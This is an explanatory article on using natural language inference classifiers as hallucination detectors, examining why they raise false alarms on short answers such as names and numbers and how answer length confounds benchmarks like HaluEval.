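# Entailment classifiers as hallucination detectors: errors on short answers and noun phrases

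## How an entailment classifier checks a claim against evidence

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Computer scientists built large NLI datasets as a general test of language understanding, and developers now also use the resulting classifiers to detect hallucinations. A developer supplies the evidence as the premise and a language model's output as the hypothesis, and takes a lack of entailment as a sign that the output goes beyond the evidence. "Hallucination" here means output that the given evidence does not entail, whether or not it is true.

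These classifiers were trained mostly on pairs of full sentences. Much of what language models produce is shorter, such as a name, a date or an item in a list. On such output, the classifiers often report missing support even when the evidence plainly contains the answer.

### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

An NLI classifier assigns one of three labels to each pair of texts. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) defined the labels through their instructions to the annotators of MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs. Each annotator read a line of text and wrote three new sentences about it: one that was definitely correct given the line (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral), and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction).

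Take an invented premise: "The museum opened in 1887 and moved to its present building in 1931."

- Entailment: "The museum opened in the nineteenth century."
- Neutral: "The museum charges no entrance fee."
- Contradiction: "The museum has never changed buildings."

Hallucination detection usually treats the neutral and contradiction labels the same way. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* that everything in a summary should follow from its source, so a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts is also an error. By this standard, correct background knowledge added to a summary is accurate but unsupported.

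### From two texts to a flag

A tokeniser first splits the evidence (the premise) and the claim (the hypothesis) into word pieces and places them in one sequence, with a marker between the two texts. The network processes the sequence as a whole, so its representation of each word in the claim also depends on the words of the evidence. Laurer's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli* gives the code for one popular classifier of this type, including the single line that joins the texts. The classifier learned from 763,913 pairs in MultiNLI and two other datasets.

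The network then outputs three raw numbers, one for each label, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all three, so the probabilities are always positive and add up to one. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, got the same kind of output from a text-generating network. They trained it to answer with a single letter, e, n or c, and applied the softmax to its scores for those letters. They also warn that these probabilities are not calibrated, so an entailment probability of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such claims have support. The probabilities are still worth keeping, because a claim with an entailment probability of 0.95 and one with 0.60 get the same label.

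Next, the three probabilities become one score. Two formulas are common:

- 1 − P(entailment), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as support weakens;
- P(entailment) − P(contradiction), which runs from −1 to 1 and falls as support weakens.

Suppose the classifier returns 0.80 for entailment, 0.15 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction for the claim "The museum opened in the nineteenth century". (These probabilities and those in the next paragraph are invented.) The first formula gives 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 and the second gives 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, both of which indicate support.

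The formulas score claims differently when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. If the sentence about the entrance fee gets 0.04 for entailment, 0.92 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction, then 1 − P(entailment) is 0.96, close to the value a contradiction would get. The difference between entailment and contradiction is 0.00, halfway between firm support and firm contradiction. The difference therefore gives more information about the kind of error, but it leaves neutral claims in the middle of the scale.

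The last step is to apply a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item as unsupported. With 1 − P(entailment) and a threshold of 0.5, the detector passes the nineteenth-century claim at 0.20 and flags the entrance-fee claim at 0.96. The difference score is higher for supported claims, so a developer has to reverse its sign or flag items that score below the threshold. Zero would be a poor threshold for this score because it catches contradictions but passes many claims that the evidence never mentions. Some developers keep 0.5 as a default, and others choose the threshold using labelled examples. Because the probabilities are uncalibrated, a threshold that works well on one collection of texts may work badly on another.

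### Long evidence and long answers

Real source documents are much longer than the premises in the classifiers' training data. The average premise length ranged from 17 to 80 tokens (word pieces) across the five training datasets that Schuster and colleagues combined. Many networks accept at most 512 tokens, and a system that cuts off the rest may discard the sentence that supports the claim. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, accuracy dropped even below that limit, once premises passed about 400 tokens.

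The usual answer is to split both sides. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, divide the document and the summary into sentences and run the classifier on every pair. Their worked example has four document sentences and three summary sentences, with these entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
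| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

They reason that a claim needs support from only one place in the source, so they keep the highest value in each column. The third summary sentence has no such support. When they gave the classifier the whole document and the whole summary at once, it returned an entailment probability of 0.91 despite the unsupported sentence.

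The detector still has to combine the three column values into one verdict on the summary. Their mean is 0.67 and their minimum is 0.04. Expressed as 1 − P(entailment), these are 0.33 and 0.96, so at a threshold of 0.5 the mean passes the summary and the minimum flags it. The minimum is the stricter rule, but a single mistaken low score on a supported sentence is enough to flag the whole summary. The mean did better on Laban and colleagues' benchmark of six collections of machine-written news summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% against 68.8% for the minimum. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported items that a detector passes and the share of unsupported items that it flags, so guessing yields 50%. Schuster and colleagues found almost no difference between the two rules after they added a second pass, in which the classifier received the most relevant source sentences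 together.

That second pass helps when splitting the evidence leaves half of a fact in one chunk and half in another, so that neither chunk entails the claim. Larger chunks also help, provided the classifier can handle them. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) checked each summary sentence against premises of different lengths. Balanced accuracy was 75.1% with single source sentences, 76.1% with the best few sentences joined together, and 76.4% with as much of the document as fitted into 500 tokens. Some other NLI models got considerably worse with long premises. Full summary sentences were the best hypotheses tested. Accuracy fell to 72.3% when the summary was left whole, and to 73.3% when it was cut into short spans that each carried one fact and were checked against the best few source sentences.

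Using the difference score also means choosing whether to take the support and contradiction scores from the same chunk, since the chunk that best supports a claim may not be the one that most contradicts it. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) pick the two chunks separately in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*.

### How the method came into use

The first results, from Falke and colleagues, were discouraging. They used an NLI classifier to score many machine-generated summaries of each news article and select the best. On their test articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, and they concluded that models trained on NLI datasets "transfer poorly" to checking summaries. SummaC later reached the opposite conclusion by comparing sentence pairs. On its benchmark, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, compared with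 61.3% for a classifier that read the document and summary whole. Adding a small trained layer that used all the values in a column, instead of only the highest, raised the accuracy to 74.4%.

Laban and colleagues credited the gain to sentence-level scoring, but this can only partly explain it, because Falke and colleagues had already taken the best source sentence for each summary sentence and averaged the results. The classifiers had also improved. The 2019 test used an older network. A newer one, BERT, had cut the share of incorrect summaries on the validation articles from 42% to 28%, but the team did not have it available for the final test. The SummaC experiments also suggest that the choice of classifier matters. With a classifier trained on MultiNLI alone, moving from whole texts to sentence pairs raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With one also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking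 dataset in which small changes to the evidence alter the verdict, the simple method scored 72.1% on both whole texts and sentence pairs.

The published SummaC figures warrant some caution. Glover and colleagues noticed that the paper describes the score as P(entailment), while the released code subtracts P(contradiction) from it by default. When they ran both versions on sentence pairs, plain entailment scored 75.1% and the difference scored 69.0%. The published figure of 72.1% used thresholds tuned on the test data. With the longer premise, the two formulas scored nearly the same, at 76.4% and 75.8%, so the advantage of plain entailment depends on the rest of the set-up.

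### Why small classifiers are still in use

By 2026 a developer can ask a large language model whether the evidence supports an answer, but small entailment classifiers are still used because they are cheap and fast and need only the two texts. They therefore work even when the model that generated the answer is behind a commercial interface, where detectors that read its internal states or word probabilities can't be used. They also run on modest hardware. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) scored about four candidates a second on a laptop processor in their benchmark of answers, dialogue and summaries.

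The same economics have also produced "decision models", which choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each. They are not NLI encoders, but developers use their output in the same way. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. On 2,675 responses with source texts, the two best decision models matched the large generative model gpt-6-sol, with a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. The cheapest of them cost 9 cents for the whole set, compared with almost 11 dollars for gpt-6-sol. Across all the tasks in the study, the decision models took 0.22 to 0.62 seconds to answer, and gpt-6-sol took 1.6 to 2.6 seconds.

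Low cost does not guarantee accuracy, and the evidence on ordinary NLI classifiers is mixed. In a 2024 competition on hallucination detection, Fallah, Gooran and colleagues (2024), in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06*, got an accuracy of 0.78 from one, better than any of their judges built from language models with seven billion parameters. The order was reversed when Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, ran Laurer's classifier on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, where the language model Qwen3 8B reached 0.79. (Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the labels, so that rare labels weigh as much as common ones.)

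Part of that gap probably comes from how they combined the probabilities. They left out the neutral values, rescaled the other two to sum to one, and returned a definite verdict whenever either reached 0.52. The detector could therefore return "not enough evidence" only when support and contradiction were nearly equal, yet half of the claims had that label. A weak result for an NLI detector can reflect how the classifier's output is processed as much as the classifier itself.

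### False alarms and misses

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags supported content as unsupported, and makes a miss when it accepts unsupported content. Lowering the threshold on 1 − P(entailment) produces more false alarms and fewer misses.

A single accuracy figure can hide which type of error is more common. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the decision model pplx raised false alarms on 3.2% of supported responses and missed 31.5% of unsupported ones. For gpt-6-sol, the rates were 28.8% and 5.9%. The two models have the same balanced accuracy, but users would see good answers rejected far more often with gpt-6-sol.

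The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a paper treats as positive, so readers have to check the definition before comparing error rates across papers. Liu and colleagues call an item positive when it contains a hallucination, so their false positive is a false alarm. In SummaC, the positive items are the consistent summaries, so a false positive is a miss, meaning an inconsistent summary classified as consistent.

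### Full sentences and bare phrases

All the hypotheses so far have been full sentences. "The museum opened in 1887", for example, is either true or false. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, so both have to be statements.

A bare phrase is a hypothesis with no main clause, such as a name, a number, a noun phrase or a list item. "1887", for example, is not a claim by itself. The same premise can support it as an answer to "When did the museum open?" and contradict it as an answer to "When did the museum move to its present building?" A detector that receives only the premise and "1887" has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same score. The softmax yields three probabilities that add up to one for any pair of texts, even a pair for which the question of entailment has no settled answer.

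## What published error analyses show about short answers

Faujdar and Kadvani give the most direct description of how an NLI detector fails on short answers. In their question-answering test, the false alarms were answers consisting only of an entity or a number, such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two". The misses were fluent fabrications, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". In the benchmark they used, nearly all the correct answers are short and nearly all the invented ones are long, so it is unclear whether the short form caused the false alarms.

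### One detector's errors on HaluEval

The HaluEval benchmark (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) combines questions, correct answers and supporting passages from an existing dataset, HotpotQA, with plausible but wrong answers written by ChatGPT. For one question, about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the correct answer is "Conservative" and the invented one is "Labour Party". HaluEval also has dialogue and summarisation tasks, built in a similar way.

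For each task, Faujdar and Kadvani drew 3,000 items, set the detector's threshold on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 2,000. The detector was Laurer's classifier, which was trained on MultiNLI, FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and ANLI (pairs that people wrote to defeat earlier classifiers). The premise was the passage's first 800 characters followed by the question, and the hypothesis was the answer alone. The score was 1 − P(entailment).

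On question answering, 86.5% of the answers the detector flagged were invented (its precision), and it flagged 62.5% of all invented answers (its recall). Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.795. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

These figures and the accuracy of 0.768 are enough to work out roughly how many errors of each kind there were. Call the number of invented answers *H*. The detector caught 0.625*H* of them and missed 0.375*H*. With a precision of 0.865, the false alarms come to 0.625*H* × (1/0.865 − 1), or about 0.098*H*. Altogether it made (1 − 0.768) × 2,000 = 464 errors, so 0.473*H* = 464 and *H* is about 980. The same calculation works for the other two tasks:

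| Task | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | about 95 of 1,020 correct items (9%) | about 370 of 980 invented items (38%) |
| Dialogue | about 510 of 1,020 (50%) | about 215 of 980 (22%) |
| Summarisation | about 610 of 1,020 (60%) | about 280 of 980 (29%) |

The detector therefore raised far more false alarms on summaries, which consist of full sentences, than on short answers. This does not show that short answers are easy, because each task had its own threshold and the evidence was not equally complete. The median document in the summarisation task is 3,458 characters long, so a limit of 800 characters removed about three quarters of it. When Faujdar and Kadvani doubled the limit, the AUROC on summaries rose from 0.567 to 0.629. When they split the documents and averaged the results, much as SummaC does, it reached 0.683. They did not repeat these experiments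 on question answering, so truncation may also have caused some of the false alarms on short answers.

### What the threshold hides

On question answering, the detector missed nearly four invented answers for every false alarm. Faujdar and Kadvani chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the recall minus the false alarm rate. The index gives a percentage point of either error the same weight, so the imbalance did not come from a deliberate choice to avoid false alarms.

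On the test items, the detector caught 62.5% of the invented answers and flagged 9.4% of the correct ones, so the index was 53.1 points. If the chosen threshold was also the best one for these items, no other threshold gives a larger gap between the two rates. To catch 90% of the invented answers, the detector would then have to flag at least 36.9% (90 − 53.1) of the correct ones, or about 375 answers instead of 95. The 9% false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on accepting a 38% miss rate.

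The summary figures fit two possible explanations for this trade-off. Many correct short answers may have received such high scores that only a high threshold would avoid flagging them, or many fluent fabrications may have scored as low as supported answers, so that no reasonable threshold would catch them. Faujdar and Kadvani also give the rule for choosing the threshold but not the resulting value, so it is unclear how many false alarms the detector would raise at the common default of 0.5.

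### Correct answers are short and invented answers are long

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, measured the length of the answers in HaluEval while looking for datasets to test their detector. The invented answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the invented ones. Friel and Sanyal rejected the dataset, partly because a trivial rule could separate the two kinds of answer.

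The instructions to ChatGPT probably contributed to the gap. Li and colleagues allowed each invented answer "about 5 more words" than the correct one, presumably to keep the lengths similar. But when the correct answer is "two", an invented answer with five more words is six times as long.

By Friel and Sanyal's figures, a detector that flagged every answer of 25 characters or more, without reading the evidence or the question, would wrongly flag 10% of correct answers and miss 5% of invented ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 92.5%. The NLI detector had nearly the same false alarm rate, but its balanced accuracy was about 77%.

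Faujdar and Kadvani also tested ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, on their benchmark and treated *more* overlap with the passage as a sign of hallucination. Its AUROC was 0.817, slightly above the NLI detector's 0.795. They attribute the link between overlap and hallucination to the invented answers staying on topic, but length alone could produce it. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in both texts. In a hypothetical example with a 60-word passage, a correct two-word answer copied from the passage scores 4/62, or 0.06. A wrong twelve-word answer that shares seven words with the passage, in the same order, scores 14/72, or 0.19, even though its other five words are missing from the passage.

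Answer length may also explain part of the success of Faujdar and Kadvani's best detector, which averaged the NLI score with a measure of similarity between answer and passage, giving similarity slightly more weight. This raised the AUROC to 0.873, which they take to mean that the two signals complement each other. But if similarity also rises with answer length, the gain may not carry over to data in which correct and invented answers are equally long. The combined detector's precision and recall imply that it produced more false alarms than NLI alone (about 165 against 95) but fewer misses (about 230 against 370).

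### What the length gap confounds

If Friel and Sanyal's percentages hold for the 2,000 test items, about 920 correct answers and only 50 invented ones were shorter than 25 characters. Among the longer answers, about 100 were correct and 930 invented. A detector that got a random fifth of all answers wrong would raise about 204 false alarms, 184 of them on short answers, and miss about 196 invented answers, 186 of them long. Someone reading its errors would find terse correct answers among the false alarms and fluent fabrications among the misses, as Faujdar and Kadvani did. Their examples show that a detector can reject a correct short answer, but not that it does so because the answer is short.

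Even if all 95 false alarms in this test were on answers shorter than 25 characters, the detector accepted at least about 90% of the correct answers of that length. The problem is therefore much milder than the examples suggest, but this result holds only at a threshold tuned on HaluEval. Nearly all short answers in HaluEval are correct, so tuning tends to produce a threshold that accepts them. The same threshold could miss many errors in an application where short answers are often wrong.

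Other datasets have similar gaps. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. The shortest faithful answer is one word long and the shortest hallucinated one is 28, so every answer under 28 words is faithful. On those answers, a detector can raise false alarms but can't miss a hallucination. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, trained a simple classifier on the words of HaluBench answers, without any evidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.84, and they filtered the data before testing their own detectors.

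Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report an even higher figure for HaluEval, an AUROC of 0.98 from comparing the wording of the invented and reference answers. This matters less for an NLI detector, because they are concerned with tests that put both answers into one prompt. Faujdar and Kadvani's detector received one answer at a time.

Length also helps to identify errors that models make when they are not asked to invent answers, but much less than it does on HaluEval. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small language models on questions from three datasets, with a larger model judging their answers against reference answers. Incorrect answers again tended to be longer, but when the models had seen a few example answers, length alone gave an average AUROC of only 0.67 for one and 0.69 for the other. On HaluEval, the 25-character rule, treated as a score with two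 values, would have an AUROC of 0.925.

### The missing comparison

Faujdar and Kadvani did not count errors by the length or grammatical form of the answer, and they did not rewrite any rejected answers as sentences and score them again. Either step would have been more informative than the examples. Rewriting and rescoring the answers would be the better test because it would change only their form, keeping the claim and the evidence the same.

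No published study appears to have measured how the false alarm rate changes when the same claims are scored as bare phrases and as full sentences. The closest is *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (2021), which turns each question and its answer into a declarative sentence before the entailment check. The remaining evidence is indirect.

### Malformed hypotheses that pass

Some of that evidence suggests that classifiers can accept text that is not a proper sentence. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two language models extract facts from short passages as triples of subject, relation and object. They turned the triples into text with fixed templates and used an NLI classifier, deberta-large-mnli, to check that text against the original passage.

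Some triples were incomplete. One had the subject "bar" and the relation "is at" but no object, so the template produced "Bar is at". The classifier gave this a high entailment probability. It also accepted garbled hypotheses built from a triple that linked "teammates", "interact" and "blame", all of which echoed the passage. De Santis and colleagues attribute these results to the classifier matching words in the hypothesis to words in the premise, even when the hypothesis made no sense.

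They give these cases as examples and do not count them. Their tables report how often the classifier chose entailment for triples that human annotators had labelled wrong, and the rate ranged from 0% to 86% across the four combinations of language model and dataset. The study used only 30 passages, so some of these groups must be small. The "wrong" triples also include well-formed claims that the passage does not support, so the rates are weak evidence about malformed text in particular. For example, given "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing", the classifier chose entailment for the claim that the girl steals.

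The templates produced many short, clumsy clauses, such as "Teammates communicate". The classifier still chose entailment in 85% to 97% of cases where annotators considered the triple to be stated in the passage. However, nearly all of these hypotheses, even broken ones such as "Bar is at", have a subject and a verb, unlike "Queen Margrethe II". The study therefore does not show how the same classifier would treat a name or a number on its own.

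### Full sentences that fail

Low entailment rates also occur when every hypothesis is a full sentence. Hasan (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, asked four language models 100 questions about outbreaks of four diseases in Bangladesh. An NLI classifier, bart-large-mnli, compared one sentence from each of the 400 responses with the reference passage for that question. It labelled 23 sentences (5.8%) as entailed, 246 (61.5%) as neutral and 131 (32.8%) as contradictions. A detector that flags every sentence not labelled as entailed would have flagged 94% of them.

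Phrase form cannot explain this result. A more likely cause is a mismatch between the answers and the evidence. The questions came from the passages, but the models seem to have answered from memory. An answer could then be accurate but unsupported by the passage, and neutral would be the right label. The entailment rate also depended strongly on which model wrote the answers. Of the 23 entailed sentences, 22 came from Gemini Pro, one from Mistral-7B, and none from GPT-4 or Llama 3.

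Hasan attributes the neutral labels to hedged, plausible wording and treats the contradictions as factual errors. Neither interpretation has been checked, because no person labelled the sentences for support. The study also planned to have language models judge the responses, but the file with their scores was missing, so the analysis used synthetic scores. The number of false alarms among the 377 rejected sentences is therefore unknown. Similarly, if a detector rejects most of a system's short answers and nobody has labelled them, a developer cannot tell from the rejection rate alone whether the classifier is wrong or the evidence lacks the answers.

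## Why a phrase that is not a sentence tends to be scored as unsupported

Faujdar and Kadvani attribute their false alarms on "Queen Margrethe II" and "two" to brevity, saying that such a short answer "offers too little material to confirm entailment". They did not test this explanation. Besides being shorter than a sentence, a name is not a statement, and its form is rare in the training data. The usual score also counts an undecided result as a sign of missing support.

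Some of these explanations have better evidence than others. The rarity of phrases is known from corpus statistics, and the effect of the score follows from arithmetic, but nobody has measured how much either contributes to false alarms on bare phrases. The explanation that a phrase makes no statement is an inference from linguistic theory. Shortness is the weakest explanation, because most of the available measurements are evidence against it.

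### A name makes no statement

Entailment holds only between statements, so a reader has to turn "Queen Margrethe II" into one before asking whether the evidence supports it. There are at least three candidates:

- existence: there is a person called Queen Margrethe II;
- mention: the evidence contains her name;
- answer: she is the person the question asks about.

Suppose the question was "Who opened the gallery?" The table compares these readings for three invented pieces of evidence.

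| Evidence | She exists | The text names her | She opened the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Queen Margrethe II opened the gallery in 1998." | Supported | Yes | Supported |
| "Queen Margrethe II was ill, so Princess Benedikte opened the gallery." | Supported | Yes | Contradicted |
| "The queen of Denmark opened the gallery in 1998." | Not stated | No | Not stated |

The middle column has "yes" and "no" because it concerns the wording of the text, which a simple search can check. The evidence is about a gallery. The last row is debatable, since a reader who knows who reigned in 1998 can supply the name. The MultiNLI instructions allowed annotators to use what they knew about the world, but a hallucination detector should rely on the evidence alone.

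Users care only about the last column. A classifier that took the name to mean "she exists" or "the text names her" would accept the name in the second row, where it is the wrong answer. Those readings tend to produce misses. They would produce few false alarms, because a correct answer usually appears in the evidence by name.

*(Negated) fragment answers in English* (Kim, 2025) explains how listeners get from a phrase to a statement, using the exchange "What do you want?" "Coffee." The question acts as a function, λx. want(i, x), which takes any thing x and returns the statement that the speaker, i, wants x. Applying it to coffee, c, gives want(i, c), or "I want coffee". In the same way, "Who opened the gallery?" turns the queen's name into the statement that she opened it. Without a question, there is no function to turn the name into a statement.

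The question that a phrase answers need not be spoken. A passenger who gets into a taxi and says "To the airport, please" makes a complete request, because the driver obviously needs to know the destination. Linguists call the question that an utterance addresses, spoken or not, the question under discussion. An NLI classifier receives only the two texts, without the situation that would make an unspoken question obvious.

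Other linguists disagree with Kim and hold that a short answer is a full sentence with most of its words left silent. Kim objects that it is often unclear which sentence that would be. If someone answers "Why are you so nervous?" with "Coffee", the full sentence could be "Coffee makes me nervous", "I am so nervous because of coffee" or several others. The dispute matters little for entailment checking, since both sides rely on the context, usually a question, to supply the rest of the meaning. Jacobson (2016), in *The short answer*, goes further and treats the question and its short answer as one linguistic unit, so the statement belongs to the pair rather than to the answer alone.

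Philosophers disagree about whether a name counts as an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry (Cross and Roelofsen, 2026) uses the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists would accept "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" as an answer and reject "Jimmy Carter", because they require answers to be true or false. In 1978, Pavel Tichý instead accepted only the name. But even on his view, the name has no truth value, so a premise cannot entail it.

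A short answer can also commit the speaker to more than the sentence it seems to abbreviate. In an example that Kim takes from Jacobson, someone asks "Which math professor left the party at midnight?" It is acceptable to reply "Jill left the party at midnight, but I don't think she's a math professor" but not "Jill, but I don't think she's a math professor", because answering with only the name commits the speaker to Jill being a math professor. Evidence that Jill left at midnight would support the full sentence but would not fully support the short answer.

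The definition of neutral may help explain why a classifier would reject a correct name. Williams and colleagues use that label for any hypothesis that the premise makes neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. A phrase that cannot be true or false would then be neutral almost by default. But classifiers learn from labelled pairs, not from the definition, and no published experiment shows that their scores depend on whether the hypothesis makes a statement.

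Faujdar and Kadvani's test also complicates the argument, because their premise ended with the question, so the classifier usually had everything it needed to work out the intended statement. But it had not been trained on such cases, since MultiNLI's annotators wrote hypotheses as statements about the premise, not as replies to a question inside it. A direct test would keep the evidence and the name fixed and change only the question. If the score barely moved, the classifier would not be combining the question with the answer.

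### Phrases are rare in the training data

The teams that built the two main NLI corpora ran every premise and hypothesis through the Stanford Parser, which assigns a grammatical structure to text, and counted how often it labelled the whole text as a sentence. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the share of "full sentences rather than fragments". The table gives Williams and colleagues' figures for MultiNLI, including the five genres in its training set, and for the older Stanford corpus, SNLI.

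| Corpus or genre | Premises that are sentences | Hypotheses that are sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 74% | 88% |
| MultiNLI, all genres | 91% | 98% |
| Fiction | 94% | 97% |
| Government | 90% | 97% |
| Slate magazine | 94% | 98% |
| Telephone | 71% | 97% |
| Travel | 97% | 98% |

Only the hypothesis column matters for a detector that puts the answer in the hypothesis. Many premises from the transcribed telephone calls are broken off, but annotators still wrote full sentences about them. If the overall share also holds for MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, about 8,000 hypotheses are not sentences. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives a slightly more precise share of full sentences for SNLI, 88.9%, which implies about 61,000 hypotheses that are not sentences among its 550,152 training pairs. These figures only roughly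 indicate how many hypotheses are bare phrases, because the parser makes mistakes and labels direct questions differently from statements. Neither the SNLI paper nor the MultiNLI paper reports how many hypotheses are names or numbers, or which labels the fragments received.

The instructions to annotators help explain the difference. Williams and colleagues asked annotators for sentences. They also removed lists, bibliographic references and anything shorter than eight characters from their source texts, so neither "two" nor "1887" could be a premise. A few longer phrases remained, such as "8 million in relief in the form of emergency housing". Bowman and colleagues used photo captions as premises, asked for "alternate captions" and explicitly allowed bare noun phrases.

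As a photo caption, "a dog on a beach" has a meaning it lacks elsewhere: "there is a dog on a beach in this photo", which is either true or false. One of the sample hypotheses in the SNLI instructions, "There are animals outdoors", is a full sentence of this kind. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues tied each pair to a single scene because annotators could not determine that from the words alone.

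A classifier trained on SNLI may therefore have learned to read a bare phrase as "there is ...". This existence reading could reduce false alarms on correct names, but it would also lead the classifier to accept a wrong name that appears in the evidence. The classifier that Faujdar and Kadvani used was not trained on SNLI, so it had much less chance to learn the caption convention.

In Williams and colleagues' baseline tests, ESIM, a neural network for NLI, scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MultiNLI. Training on both gave 79.7%. Fragments can explain at most part of the 26-point drop, because SNLI's captions also differ from the MultiNLI texts in subject, length and style.

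The rarity of phrases in the training data is a reason to expect unreliable verdicts on them, but rarity alone does not explain why they would tend to be scored as unsupported. MultiNLI's annotators wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the corpus design does not tie fragments to the neutral label.

If unfamiliarity is the cause, training on short answers should help. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a DeBERTa model on HaluEval, where most correct answers are short, and reports an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.97 on question answering. When the researchers removed the supporting passage and left only the question and answer, F1 fell by only one point, to 0.96. Across all three HaluEval tasks, it fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

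The paper suggests that many invented answers contain implausible names or numbers, which the model can spot without the passage. Answer length is at least as likely an explanation. By Friel and Sanyal's figures, flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would give an F1 of about 0.93 on a balanced set. The experiment cannot show whether the fine-tuned model learned to check short answers against evidence or learned that short answers in HaluEval are nearly always correct.

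Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) provide more direct evidence about unfamiliar forms in *NLI under the Microscope*. They used a language model to break 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into 3,263 "atoms", each stating one fact. For instance, "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee" yields "There are people climbing" and "The thing people are trying to get is a Frisbee". Six large language models then judged both the hypotheses and the atoms against the premises.

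A premise that entails a hypothesis must also entail each of its atoms, the smaller statements that make it up. Yet models rejected at least one atom in 11% to 30% of the hypotheses they had labelled as entailed, depending on the model, counting only atoms that the same model had labelled as following from the hypothesis. A false alarm on a short answer is the same kind of error, because the model accepts a longer statement but rejects a smaller part of it.

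Srikanth and Rudinger also read 50 inconsistent cases from GPT-4o and name unfamiliar sentence structures as one cause, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich", which are very rare in SNLI. They also mention general words ("person" where the premise has "man"), lost links between people in the two texts, and atoms that carry less information than a typical SNLI hypothesis. The last resembles Faujdar and Kadvani's "too little material".

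The study does not count how often each cause occurred. Its 50 cases come only from hypotheses that GPT-4o had labelled neutral or contradictory, so they exclude cases where it accepted the whole hypothesis but rejected a part. The atoms are all full sentences, though some are odd. The study makes it plausible that unfamiliar form causes errors, but it does not test names or numbers on their own, or small entailment classifiers.

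### The score counts indecision as missing support

A classifier does not have to judge a phrase contradictory, or even neutral, for a detector to flag it. The probabilities below are invented.

| Hypothesis | P(entailment) | P(neutral) | P(contradiction) | 1 − P(entailment) | P(entailment) − P(contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentence | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Name judged mostly neutral | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
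| Name with no preferred label | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Name judged contradictory | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.88 |

As with neutral sentences, 1 − P(entailment) gives the mostly neutral name a score close to that of the contradictory one, while the difference formula gives it a score near the middle of the scale.

If the classifier favors no label for a name, each of the three labels gets a probability of one third. Two of them, neutral and contradiction, count against support, so the name's probability of being unsupported is 0.67, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. This fills a gap in the training-data explanation, because unfamiliar phrases would cause false alarms even if the classifier favored no label. An even split may be uncommon, however. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) report that the four NLI networks they tested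 almost always gave one label more than half of the probability.

Switching to the difference formula would not help separate right names from wrong ones unless the classifier gives wrong names a noticeably higher probability of contradiction. If it treats every bare name as neutral, a correct name and one that appears nowhere in the evidence both score about 0. A threshold just below 0 then accepts both, missing the wrong name, and a threshold of 0.2 flags both, raising a false alarm on the correct one.

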